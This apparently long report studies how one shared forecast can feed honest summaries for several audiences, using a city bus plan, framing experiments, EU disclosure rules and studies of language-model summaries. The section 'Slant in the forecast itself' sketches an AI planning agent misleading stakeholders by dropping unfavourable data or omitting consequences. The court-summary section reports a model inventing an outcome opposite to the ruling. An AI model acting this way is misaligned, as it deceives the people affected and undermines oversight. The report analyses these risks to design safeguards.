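*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is more sceptical about tailoring. It starts with a developer and a regulator who read the same feature-attribution plot, a chart of how much each input contributed to a model's output, and disagree about whether it has explained anything. The paper argues that they disagree because they came with different questions. The quality of an explanation depends on the question as well as on the accuracy of the answer, a problem philosophers had already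 encountered in an older theory of scientific explanation.

The paper proposes *hospitality*, a property of the record, instead of one better chart or a separate explanation for each audience. A hospitable record contains a separate, marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about a case. The answers all come from the same decision, and the record shows where they diverge. For the bus plan, one document would answer both "Is my post safe?" and "How much will we save?", and would note that a good answer to one is a bad answer to the other.

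That is a reasonable objection to tailored summaries that replace the record. It is weaker when readers can trace the summaries back to the record, since a driver with half an hour could also look up the committee's question. But most drivers will probably read only their own page, so any divergence that matters to them has to appear there too.

### What AI safety proposals would show people

AI safety researchers have proposed separate predictive models for another purpose, controlling what an AI system may do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

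When they write about showing predictions to people, they mostly discuss assumptions. A world model makes its designers' assumptions explicit, and it should represent where each part applies and how uncertain it is. They therefore want people to be able to audit it or monitor it while the system runs. They compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers must state every premise behind their risk estimates, and regulators and the public can challenge those premises. They also expect that parties who distrust each other could check for themselves that a solution meets an agreed specification. They do not discuss summaries of the predicted consequences for different audiences.

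In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler divides the work among separate systems that generate plans, compare and evaluate them, or carry them out. Other systems must be able to act on the written plans, and people may, with caveats, be able to interpret them. He considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. In his 2023 follow-up, *Role Architectures*, he accepts that AI models may exchange messages that people can't interpret while testing proposals against predictive models. The evaluation should then favour proposals whose clear explanations stand up to scrutiny.

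Under that arrangement, people could follow the plan but not necessarily the forecast behind it. This would not be enough for the bus plan, because a reader who understood every route change would still need to see the 60% and 16-minute figures.

### One model and many views in software engineering

Software engineers have long had to describe one system to several groups. The people who run a database, audit its security or pay for it need different diagrams, but the diagrams must all describe the same system. The international standard for documenting a system's overall design, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, requires the writer to identify the stakeholders and their concerns, and to provide views that address those concerns. It also requires a record of known inconsistencies between the views. In these terms, the drivers' summary is a view, and job security is one of the concerns it addresses.

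The standard allows engineers to write the views separately and then reconcile them. Around 2010, Colin Atkinson and colleagues proposed a stricter method called orthographic software modelling, named after the front, side and top drawings of a machine part. All the information about the system goes into a *single underlying model*. Software generates each view from this model on request and writes any edits back to it. Two views can't disagree about a fact because both come from the same model.

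The drawback is that somebody has to build one model that can express everything any view needs. A later approach, Vitruvius, avoids some of this work by keeping the separate models engineers already use and adding explicit rules that carry changes in one over to the others. The bus table is small enough for a single model. A real city would have its timetable, payroll and injury records in different databases, and might do better with one short record that points to them.

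The comparison with generated diagrams doesn't extend to drafting. A language model writing a paragraph from the record can add a claim that isn't in it, so the city still has to check the text. A program that generates a diagram can't add elements this way because it selects from the underlying model by fixed rules.

### Two rules from EU financial law

Financial regulators have to deal with prose meant to sell products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014) requires manufacturers of certain packaged investments and insurance products to publish a key information document before ordinary investors can buy them. The document must be accurate, fair, clear and not misleading, and no longer than three sides of A4. It includes the maximum possible loss, some performance scenarios and the assumptions behind those scenarios.

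Under Article 9, a seller's marketing that contains specific information about the product may not include "any statement that contradicts the information contained in the key information document" or that "diminishes the significance" of that document. A check for contradictions can miss the second kind of statement. If a depot manager put up a poster telling drivers that the forecast was only a formality, the poster would not contradict any row of the table, but it would discourage drivers from reading the table.

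The regulation requires manufacturers to review the document regularly, revise it when the review shows that it needs changes, and make the new version available promptly. An investor who can show a loss from relying on a document that was misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the binding contract may claim damages. A driver who turned down another job because of a misleading notice would have no such claim under this law, so a city that wanted to give drivers similar protection would have to promise it itself.

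The rule for prospectuses covers more kinds of communication. A prospectus is a formal document that companies often have to publish before they offer shares or bonds to the public. *Article 22 Advertisements*, reproduced in the European Securities and Markets Authority's online rulebook, requires the information in an advertisement to be consistent with the prospectus and not inaccurate or misleading. Paragraph 4 requires the same consistency of all information "disclosed in an oral or written form" about the offer, even when it is not for advertising. An equivalent rule for the bus plan would cover the depot manager's answer to a question in the canteen as well as the printed notice.

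If the prospectus has not been published yet, advertisements must be consistent with the information it will have to contain. This rule is looser than fixing the record first, because a company can advertise before there is a document to check the advertisement against. The city could use the same rule for an early announcement, such as a poster that gives the start date, but it should hold anything about posts or waits until version 1.

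Under both laws, each statement is compared with one central document, and nobody has to compare the advertisements with each other. Summaries derived from one shared consequence model can likewise be checked against the model instead of each other.

### Summaries that agree and are all wrong

The shared forecast can still be wrong. If the real chance of growth is 0.2, all the summaries will understate the risk to the newest drivers. Consistency could make the mistake harder to notice, because a contradiction between two notices can make a union official suspicious. Readers may also take four notices with the same figure as four confirmations, when all four copy one estimate.

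*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review drawing on 163 works, describes how errors spread through systems that plan with a predictive model. An error may begin in the observations, the system's memory or its assumptions about how the world changes. It can then lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much an uncertain model weakens a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a result proved for n steps should hold in the real world with a probability of at least

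(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the model has a 5% chance of error each year, readers could be only about 77% (0.95⁵) confident in a promise about the next five years, even if the agent had derived it from the model correctly.

One safeguard is an independent forecast from people or systems that have not seen the agent's. It is less useful if it relies on the same evidence. A consultant who looks at the same ten cities will probably also arrive at 0.4, and that agreement would add very little. If the second forecast is different, such as 0.2, the record should show both figures rather than the average of 0.3, which neither forecaster believes.

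The city can also compare the forecast with what happens, though some rows are much easier to check than others. It can measure waits within weeks. After a year it will know whether ridership grew, but that one result can't show whether 0.4 was a good estimate, because a probability of 0.4 allows for either outcome.

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

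| Forecast of growth | Score if ridership grows | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Average scores start to show who forecasts better over several dozen plans, whereas the better score on a single plan goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability. A city therefore has good reason to keep its old versions and their results.

Injuries are even harder to check. Assuming they happen independently, there is a 42% chance of two or fewer in the first year even if the average rises from 2 a year to 3, and a 32% chance of three or more if the average stays at 2. One year's count could therefore easily be misleading. The city would need several years of data, and similar streets without the new buses for comparison. Comparing the forecast with outcomes therefore gives the quickest answers about the timetable, which was the least uncertain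 part of the forecast.

Even so, early results may arrive in time to act on. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching a deployed AI system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and disabling the system if they appear. Where switching it off would be unsafe, as with the controller of a moving car, they want a trustworthy backup. A bus network is more like the car, since it can't be shut down overnight without stranding riders. But the department has a year between the new timetable and the first job cuts. If outer riders are waiting 20 minutes in October instead of 16, the department can issue a new version of the record and reopen the decision before anyone loses a job.

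### Slant in the forecast itself

If every summary must be derived from the forecast, an agent that wants a favourable reception has a reason to alter the forecast itself. It could decide that three of the ten cities, all of which failed to gain riders, were not comparable and drop them. That would leave four successes out of seven, raising the chance of growth from 0.4 to 0.57. Every summary would then repeat the new figure and pass any check against the record.

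An agent could mislead stakeholders even more effectively by leaving consequences out of the record. If the record contained only the average wait, no summary derived from it could include the 16-minute wait for outer riders. An agent could also end the record's time span after the first year, which would leave out both the job cuts and the savings.

This can happen without bad intent. Giabbanelli and Agrawal note that a simulation produces too much output to give to a language model in full. A developer may have to reduce it to statistics first, and so decides which trends are important and how to describe them before the modellers see a summary.

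It helps to have independent systems evaluate the plans that others generate, as in Drexler's scheme. For the bus plan, the agent that designed the routes should not make the final judgment about their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked, placing causal models that human experts have fully audited above black-box simulators. An auditor of the bus record would start with the source column and ask why it listed seven cities and not ten.

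The affected groups can find gaps that an expert might miss. If outer riders have named their wait as a required item, a record that gives only an average is visibly incomplete. Giabbanelli and Agrawal describe a similar case in public health, where a rule that keeps new fast-food outlets away from schools may push them into other places, including deprived areas, or lead owners to re-register under a different business category. They suggest that business owners, young people, planners and obesity researchers might notice such effects if they examined a simulation of the rule together, and might ask the modellers for changes.

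A shared model at least puts most of the slant in one place. An auditor with enough time and statistical training can start from one table instead of working out the hidden assumptions behind four separate notices. The drivers' union may not have such a person, and the city could reasonably pay for someone the union chooses.

### When a group rejects the forecast

Suppose the union does look at the sources and finds that five of the ten cities cut fares when they redrew their routes. Three of those five gained riders. This city doesn't plan to cut fares, so the union bases its estimate on the other five cities, only one of which gained riders, and puts the chance of growth at 0.2.

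*Neutral Substrates* (2026) deals with records that institutions, auditors, courts and affected people all have to use, although they may never agree about what caused an event or who was responsible. If the shared part of a record adopts one side's interpretation, people who reject that interpretation may no longer be able to rely on the record. The paper recommends keeping the contested claim and attributing it. For example, "The chance of growth is 0.4" becomes "the agent estimates 0.4 from ten cities", alongside "the union estimates 0.2 from five". Both sides can accept both sentences because each only reports who estimated what.

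The second estimate affects more than the drivers' page:

| | Agent's estimate | Union's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that ridership grows | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Risk to each of the 60 newest drivers | 60% | 80% |
| Average expected saving, per year from year two | 2.4 million | 3.2 million |

The union's 80% estimate makes the plan look worse for its members and better for a committee that wants to save money, so the agent has to rewrite the claims for both groups. "There is a 60% chance that 60 posts will go" is now one party's opinion, so the summaries should say that the agent estimates the chance at 60% and the union estimates it at 80%.

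An open record could fill up with bad estimates. A company that sells buses might submit a 0.9 chance of growth with no evidence. The city could require anyone who submits a dissenting estimate to fill in the same fields as the original, including the source, so readers can see when an estimate has none. Someone still has to decide whose estimates to admit. *Neutral Substrates* has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only the interpretive frameworks that count as admissible.

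An outer rider who thinks her longer wait unfair is objecting to the plan, so a new estimate would not answer her.

Recording both estimates lets each group check whether the dispute matters to its own decision, though it doesn't tell anyone which estimate to act on. If the committee would approve the plan at either figure, it can vote without settling the argument about fares. A recently hired driver might stay if the figure is 60% but leave if it is 80%, and would have good reason to ask about those five cities.

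## Choosing the wording and the figures

Even after the city has fixed the shared consequence model, the agent can describe each row in several true ways. If ridership does not grow, 60 of the 600 drivers lose their posts, which also means that 540 keep them. Serious pedestrian injuries on the new corridors rise by 50%, which is one more injury a year. *Framing* is the choice among descriptions of the same facts, and *selection* is the choice of which true consequences to mention. A summary can be derived from the record whichever choices the agent makes, but experiments show that these choices can change readers' decisions.

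### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first was chosen by 72% of the group.

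Another 155 students saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky options. People treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra life matters a little less to them than the one before. A square root has this shape, so it can stand in for the value that people place on a number of lives:

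| Wording | First programme | Second programme | More attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 | First |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3 | Second |

The square root is only an illustration. In the full theory, losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, and people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should.

The same reversal could happen with driver posts. Suppose the department had an alternative plan that would cut 36 posts whatever happened to ridership. The agent's plan also cuts 36 on average, because it has a 60% chance of cutting 60 and a 40% chance of cutting none. The department could write that the alternative saves 24 of the 60 threatened posts, while the agent's plan has a 40% chance of saving all 60. It could also write that 36 drivers will lose their posts under the alternative, while the agent's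 plan has a 40% chance that nobody will. If drivers reacted as the students did, more of them would vote for the alternative after reading the first wording, and more would vote for the agent's plan after reading the second.

The word "if" can also change a choice. Tversky and Kahneman offered 81 people either a 25% chance of winning $30 or a 20% chance of winning $45, and 42% chose the $30. Another 85 people faced the same overall odds in a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive the option they had chosen beforehand, either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. This time 74% chose the $30. Participants seemed to disregard the first stage and treat the $30 as certain, which Tversky and Kahneman called the pseudocertainty effect.

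"If ridership grows, no driver's post will go" has the same form. It gives drivers a guarantee that applies only if ridership grows, which has just a 40% chance of happening.

### Survival and mortality figures

Experts might be expected to see through the wording, so McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) and their colleagues included 424 physicians in a study of treatment choices, along with 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions. Everyone imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some saw figures for survival:

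| Of 100 people treated | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Are alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Are alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others saw the same figures as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In their 1986 review, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% preferred radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about mortality. Avoiding a 10% risk of immediate death seems to matter more to people than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The wording affected experienced physicians as strongly as the patients.

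Surgery also looked better to all three groups when the figures gave life expectancy instead of the probability of being alive at each point. The illnesses were imagined, so the study can't show how a patient with cancer would choose. But it gives the city a reason not to assume that the finance committee's experience with figures will protect its members from these effects.

### How large framing effects are

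Later studies have usually found a smaller effect than the disease problem did. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Anton Kühberger pooled the results of 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants. The average difference between the two wordings was 0.31 standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). Steiger and Kühberger reanalysed the data in 2018 with a method that corrects for journals' preference for significant results, and got 0.52. The size of the effect depended heavily on the design of the task.

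The largest direct replication was part of the first *Many Labs* project, which Klein and colleagues published in 2014. They gave a version of the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half its original size but still substantial.

The newest results on people are harder to interpret. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave 198 students four choices between a safe option and a gamble. Before each choice, students could open up to four cards with more information. When they opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But all the students answered the gain questions first, and those questions were about a disease and a reserve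 fund, while the loss questions were about a storm and a wildfire. Topic, order or fatigue could explain part of the gap, and students who opened more cards may have been more careful to begin with.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) also tested 360 people in the United States on choices between uncertain payoffs. The wording influenced them, but considerably less than it influenced some language models.

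All of this is *risky-choice framing*, which presents the outcomes of a safer option and a gamble as gains or losses. In 1998 Levin, Schneider and Gaeth distinguished it from two other kinds. One is *attribute framing*, which describes a single feature positively or negatively. In 1988 Levin and Gaeth had found that people rated ground beef more highly when it was labelled 75% lean than when it was labelled 25% fat, though tasting the beef reduced the difference. "540 of 600 posts will stay" is attribute framing, and drivers can't try out the new staffing level before they vote.

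*Goal framing* stresses either what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting, as in "vote for the plan and wait 6 minutes" and "reject the plan and keep waiting 10". It seems to matter much less, at least in health campaigns. In 2007, O'Keefe and Jensen pooled 93 studies of messages about preventing disease and found a correlation of only 0.03 between the framing and how persuasive people found the message. An agent that only reports consequences should not urge anyone to vote either way, so it has little use for goal framing.

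In a trial in Croatia, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, attribute framing also had no detectable effect on how effective readers thought a treatment was or how ready they were to use it. The 91 readers saw a summary of medical evidence with the results worded either positively or negatively. With about 45 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size Kühberger found.

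### "By 50%" or "by one a year"

A writer who reports a change has to choose between a relative figure and an absolute one. Cochrane's 2011 review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* gives the example of an osteoporosis drug that reduces the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%. The relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points. A third measure, the number needed to treat, is 20, because 20 people must take the drug for one of them to avoid a fracture.

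The review combined 35 studies with 83 comparisons. When people read the relative reduction instead of the absolute one, they perceived the benefit as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found the figure more persuasive, by 0.66, but they understood the two formats about equally well. Health professionals responded much as consumers did.

The evidence has limits for a public plan. None of the studies included policy makers, who would be the closest match for the finance committee, and none measured what people did afterwards. The reviewers rated the overall quality of the evidence as moderate.

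Individual studies have found very large differences. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, primary care physicians imagined being a 55-year-old woman with the option of taking a drug for ten years. When told that the drug would reduce her risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% of 132 physicians said they would take it. When told that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% of 136 did. Both wordings describe a fall in risk from 2% to 1%.

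That comparison changes two things at once, since the first question gives a relative figure about death and the second gives an absolute figure about survival. The first question also leaves out the starting risk. A 50% reduction could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and a sensible person might take the drug in one case but not the other. Giving a relative figure without its baseline is therefore partly a matter of selection, because it omits a fact the reader needs.

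I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a survey of doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva that presented the same drug result in different formats. The researchers told one group that a new drug kept 96% of patients alive compared with 94% for the old one, another that mortality was 4% compared with 6%, and another that the new drug cut mortality by a third. A fourth group saw all three versions. The format changed how beneficial people thought the drug was, and doctors were about as susceptible as patients.

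For the bus plan, the two kinds of figure look like this:

| Consequence | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Serious pedestrian injuries on the corridors | Up 50% | From 2 a year to 3 |
| Average wait, all riders | Down 20% | From 10 minutes to 8 |
| Wait for the inner 80% of riders | Down 40% | From 10 minutes to 6 |
| Wait for the outer 20% of riders | Up 60% | From 10 minutes to 16 |
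| Driver posts, if ridership does not grow | Down 10% | From 600 to 540 |

An agent that wanted support could write, "Average waits fall by 20%, with one more serious injury a year." An opponent could write, "Serious injuries rise by 50% to save the average rider two minutes." Both sentences are true, but each gives a relative figure for the effect the writer wants to look large and an absolute figure for the effect the writer wants to look small.

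Medical journals mix measures in this way quite often. For *Improving depiction of benefits and harms* (2007), Sedrakyan and Shih briefly reviewed articles in high-impact journals. Among studies that reported both benefits and harms, one in three used different measures for the two. They argue that this tends to exaggerate one side and play down the other. The review was preliminary, and it doesn't show that researchers chose their measures to mislead. A team might report its main result as a ratio because the statistical software produces one, and then count the side effects.

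Relative figures can exaggerate harms as well as benefits. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, respondents decided whether to recommend a medication that doubled the risk of breast cancer. The share recommending it fell by more than two-thirds when they saw only the relative increase, but by less when they saw the absolute risks, which were very low. Corridor residents who read only that injuries will rise by 50% might imagine something much worse than one more injury a year, although that injury would still matter to the person hurt.

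### When readers see only one side

Many of the favourable sentences about the bus plan mislead by leaving facts out. Readers could protect themselves by asking what was left out, but experiments suggest they often don't do this well enough.

In 1996 Brenner, Koehler and Tversky gave people short accounts of legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for refusing to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Everyone read the same background facts. Some then read one lawyer's arguments, while others read both sides', and all of them predicted what a jury would decide. People who read one side knew they were seeing only that side, and could have worked out many of the opposing arguments from the background. Even so, their predictions favoured the side they had read, and they were more confident than people who had read both. Asking them to consider the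 strength of the other side's case reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

A driver who reads a summary written for drivers is in a similar position. She may know that the committee has its own copy and still not allow for what that copy contains. The higher confidence is also a problem for the city, which can't rely on a misinformed group to feel unsure and ask questions.

Economists have studied a stricter version of the problem, in which the writer can leave things out but can't lie. Their theory predicts that omissions shouldn't fool anyone. In a simple example, a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it or stay silent. The sender earns more if the receiver guesses high, while the receiver earns more by guessing correctly. If receivers guessed 3 whenever they saw nothing, senders with a 4 or a 5 would show it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so senders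 with a 3 would show theirs as well. The average would then fall to 1.5, and senders with a 2 would show theirs too. Only senders with a 1 would have no reason to show it, so the receiver should assume that a silent sender has the lowest number.

Jin, Luca and Martin published a laboratory test of this game in 2021. Senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones, as the theory would at first suggest. But when senders stayed silent, receivers guessed too high on average. They were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they received repeated feedback about what senders had hidden.

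The receivers in that game knew that the sender had seen a number, and they could play many rounds. People who live on the new corridors may not know that the agent forecast injuries, and their city might redraw its bus network only once in a generation. A notice that mentions only shorter waits is therefore unlikely to make many residents suspect a rise in injuries, so the rules on required items have to ensure the disclosure that readers' suspicion would, in theory, bring about.

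### Are the two descriptions really equivalent?

David Mandel disputes that framing effects show a mistake by the reader. He argues that people don't understand the two versions of the disease problem as equivalent. Many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean *at least* 400. On that reading, the first version describes a better outcome than the second, so choosing differently is reasonable.

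Mandel tested this in experiments published in 2014. The framing effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact, and returned when the wording said "at least". In another experiment, most people read the ordinary wording as "at least" without prompting.

The original problem also describes only one result of the certain option, either the people saved or the people who die, but gives both possible results of the gamble. DeKay and Dou (2024) created 81 versions by pairing 18 descriptions, some matched across the two frames and some not, and tested them on two samples of 906 and 521 people. The mismatch in how the options were described explained part of the effect, but a considerable effect remained in the balanced set.

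If Mandel is right, the case for calling the students irrational is much weaker, but the agent's problem is worse. A driver who reads "540 posts will stay" may think 560 could stay, while one who reads "60 posts will go" may fear 80 could go. They would then believe different things about the same forecast, even though the agent copied both numbers correctly. Giving both numbers, as in "exactly 60 of the 600 posts will go and 540 will stay", rules out both readings.

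Sher and McKenzie raised another objection in 2006. They accept that the descriptions are logically equivalent, but argue that a speaker's choice between them still carries information. In related experiments, people were more likely to call a glass half empty when it had previously been full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can infer that the glass was probably fuller before. Similarly, people who hear an operation's survival rate may infer that the doctor thinks well of the operation.

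This also supports the reader's reasoning, but it assumes that speakers choose their words for ordinary reasons. An agent that picks whichever wording a group will like best doesn't meet that assumption. Drivers who read "540 posts will stay" might reasonably but wrongly infer that the department had expected to keep fewer, when in fact all 600 would stay without the plan. Because the inference is reasonable, the city can't excuse slanted wording by saying that readers should have ignored it.

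### Readers that are language models

Some readers will probably ask a chatbot whether to support the plan, so the wording also has to work for language models, which can add their own slant when they write. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, 2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes decisions, stating the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The models' recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain"; it switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6%. Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models, which chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording when they had no extra information. Reading a few cards of information usually narrowed the gap, but most of the cards counted against the gamble, which may explain part of the change. Ge and colleagues found that models trained to reason were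 largely insensitive to gain and loss wording when choosing between payoffs. That result may not carry over to advice, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they counted as a reasoning model, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of the cases in Zhang's study. Subtler changes can matter too. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Framing Matters*, 2026) kept the facts of a scenario but described them in language that favoured one set of values. Three small models reversed 36% to 47% of their decisions on average, compared with 18% to 22% after an ordinary paraphrase. These tests mostly used older or smaller models, so the city would need to test the models its residents use.

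### Rules for writing the sentences

The first rule is to give both sides of a number, such as 60 posts going and 540 staying. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in their 1986 review that people would choose consistently if they converted every description into one standard form, but noted that people don't do this spontaneously. The agent can do it for them. The most direct test so far is on language models. When Zhang and colleagues stated the chances of both success and failure, the share of recommendations that changed with the framing fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. The models varied about that much when they answered the same question repeatedly. Telling the models to look past the framing helped less, reducing the share to 22.8%. For people, experiments by Mandel and by DeKay and Dou support fuller descriptions, but they don't show that giving both numbers removes every framing effect. One number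 still has to come first, so the city should keep the same order in every summary that reports them.

A conditional sentence should state how likely its condition is. "If ridership grows, all 600 posts stay" should include the 40% chance of growth, because people in the two-stage game treated a conditional prize as a certain one. The chance should be given as a number, not a word such as "unlikely". *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written health information and found that people thought side effects were more probable when the risk was described in words than in numbers. The trials didn't cover job losses, but one driver could read "a real possibility" as 10% and another as 60%.

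Changes should appear as absolute numbers with their baseline. For example, "from 2 serious injuries a year to 3" is better than "up 50%". Cochrane's reviewers see strong logical arguments against giving relative values alone, because such values don't allow a fair comparison of benefits with harms. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites an earlier review in which people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when given the percentages with and without treatment than when given the relative reduction.

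Absolute numbers can still affect how large a risk seems. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, reports that people perceived a risk as lower when they were shown the baseline first and then the increase. For the corridors, a baseline of 2 injuries a year could make one more look minor. Residents may also want to know their own risk, which depends on how many people walk there. The forecast doesn't give that number, so this is another question for whoever maintains it.

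A summary should give benefits and harms in the same kind of measure and put them together. If it gives waits as "from 10 minutes to 6", it should give injuries as "from 2 a year to 3" and not as a percentage. Sedrakyan and Shih recommend frequencies for both. The figures should appear together because people tend not to combine them on their own. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once, one between possible winnings and one between possible losses. Of these people, 73% picked a combination that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the combination that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the totals already worked out, all of them chose the better combination.

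An average should appear beside the figures for each subgroup. None of these experiments tested this rule directly, so it rests mainly on arithmetic. The average wait would also be 8 minutes under a plan that helped the outer routes most, with inner riders waiting 9 minutes and outer riders waiting 4. An outer rider who reads only the average can't tell which plan the city has proposed, and the results of Jin, Luca and Martin suggest that she may not be suspicious enough to ask.

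Under these rules, the riders' sentence becomes "From 1 September, 80 riders in every 100 will wait 6 minutes instead of 10, and the other 20 will wait 16 minutes instead of 10." The residents' notice could use the same sentence and add, "We expect serious pedestrian injuries on the new corridors to rise from an average of 2 a year to 3, though the evidence for this figure is weak."

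## Drafting the summaries with a language model

An employee who knew these rules could write four notices about one bus plan in an afternoon. An agent that proposes plans all year will probably use a language model to draft the notices. The obvious way to get a notice for drivers is to tell the model that drivers will read it, but this can change which facts the model includes as well as its wording.

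### Two hundred court decisions

Law is a good place to look for this effect, because lawyers on opposite sides read the same judgment for different purposes. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two language models summarise 200 randomly chosen decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half from criminal law and half from private law. The models were OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each wrote four summaries of every decision, which made 1,600 in all. Shortened and translated from German, the prompts for the criminal cases were:

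| Role | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| None | Summarise the judgment. |
| Judge | You must decide impartially. Summarise the facts, then the legal arguments. |
| Prosecutor | You must establish the truth, considering facts for and against the accused. Summarise the facts, then the legal arguments. |
| Defence lawyer | You represent a client in a similar situation to the accused. Summarise the arguments that help your client and the facts that support them, and answer the prosecution's likely objections. |

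For the private-law cases, a plaintiff's lawyer and a respondent's lawyer replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, with prompts like the defence lawyer's.

Besides naming a reader, the defence prompt includes an instruction to give one side's arguments, so a one-sided summary is partly a result of the model following its instructions. The equivalent for the bus plan would be "Give the drivers the points in the plan's favour and answer their likely objections". The prompts for all three legal roles also specified professional vocabulary and a set logical structure, while the prompt with no role specified neither. The study's results therefore don't separate the effect of the role from the effects of the other instructions.

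One of the criminal cases shows how far the summaries could differ. A man's Swiss residence permit ran out in December 2005, and he said he had stayed on because the renewal of his Serbian passport was late. The authorities deported him, later sentenced him to 30 days in prison, and announced the sentence in an official gazette. They arrested him when he came back in 2011, and he asked for a new chance to object. The court refused, reasoning that he had been through similar proceedings and should have expected a decision and made sure he would hear about it.

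The summaries for a judge, for a prosecutor and for no role all report that he lost, but neither defence summary does. o1's sets out the arguments he could make. Llama's concludes that he was not at fault and that reopening the deadline is justified, the opposite of what the court decided. A defence lawyer with a similar client might find either summary useful if she had also read the judgment, but if she had read only Llama's, she could reasonably think he had won. In the terms used for the bus plan, both summaries leave out a required item, and Llama's also contains a claim that is not derived from the record.

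### Measuring the favourability gap

To measure slant across all the cases, Cho and colleagues used a procedure with four steps:

1. A language model extracts the relevant facts from the full judgment, such as who did what and when.
2. A model labels each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one party, which is the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones.
3. A model checks whether each fact appears in the summary, in any wording.
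4. A program calculates the *favourability gap*, which is the share of favourable facts that the summary includes minus the share of unfavourable facts that it includes.

They then repeated the procedure for the court's legal reasoning. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did the extracting, labelling and checking.

The same calculation works for the bus plan. The record contains two items that drivers would welcome: a 40% chance that every post stays, and no cuts before the second year. It contains three that they would not: a 60% chance that 60 posts go, the choice of the newest drivers to lose them, and more serious injuries on the corridors. A notice that mentioned both welcome items but only the 60% chance from the other list would have a gap of

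2/2 − 1/3 = 0.67.

A notice would have a gap of zero whether it included all five items or none of them. The measure also gives every item the same weight, so leaving out the loss of 60 posts counts the same as leaving out the injuries. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a summary is complete for its audience.

Cho and colleagues found the following gaps for the criminal cases, in percentage points with the spread in brackets. A positive number favours the defence.

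| Summary | Facts, judged by GPT-4o | Facts, judged by DeepSeek | Reasoning, judged by GPT-4o | Reasoning, judged by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 (5.5) | 4.8 (8.2) | −4.4 (5.2) | −6.1 (4.9) |
| Judge | 2.6 (2.2) | 3.0 (3.4) | −7.1 (3.9) | −9.7 (4.8) |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 (1.3) | 1.9 (3.9) | −9.3 (4.8) | −10.5 (5.7) |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 (2.2) | 4.1 (4.7) | −2.5 (7.3) | −3.6 (5.7) |
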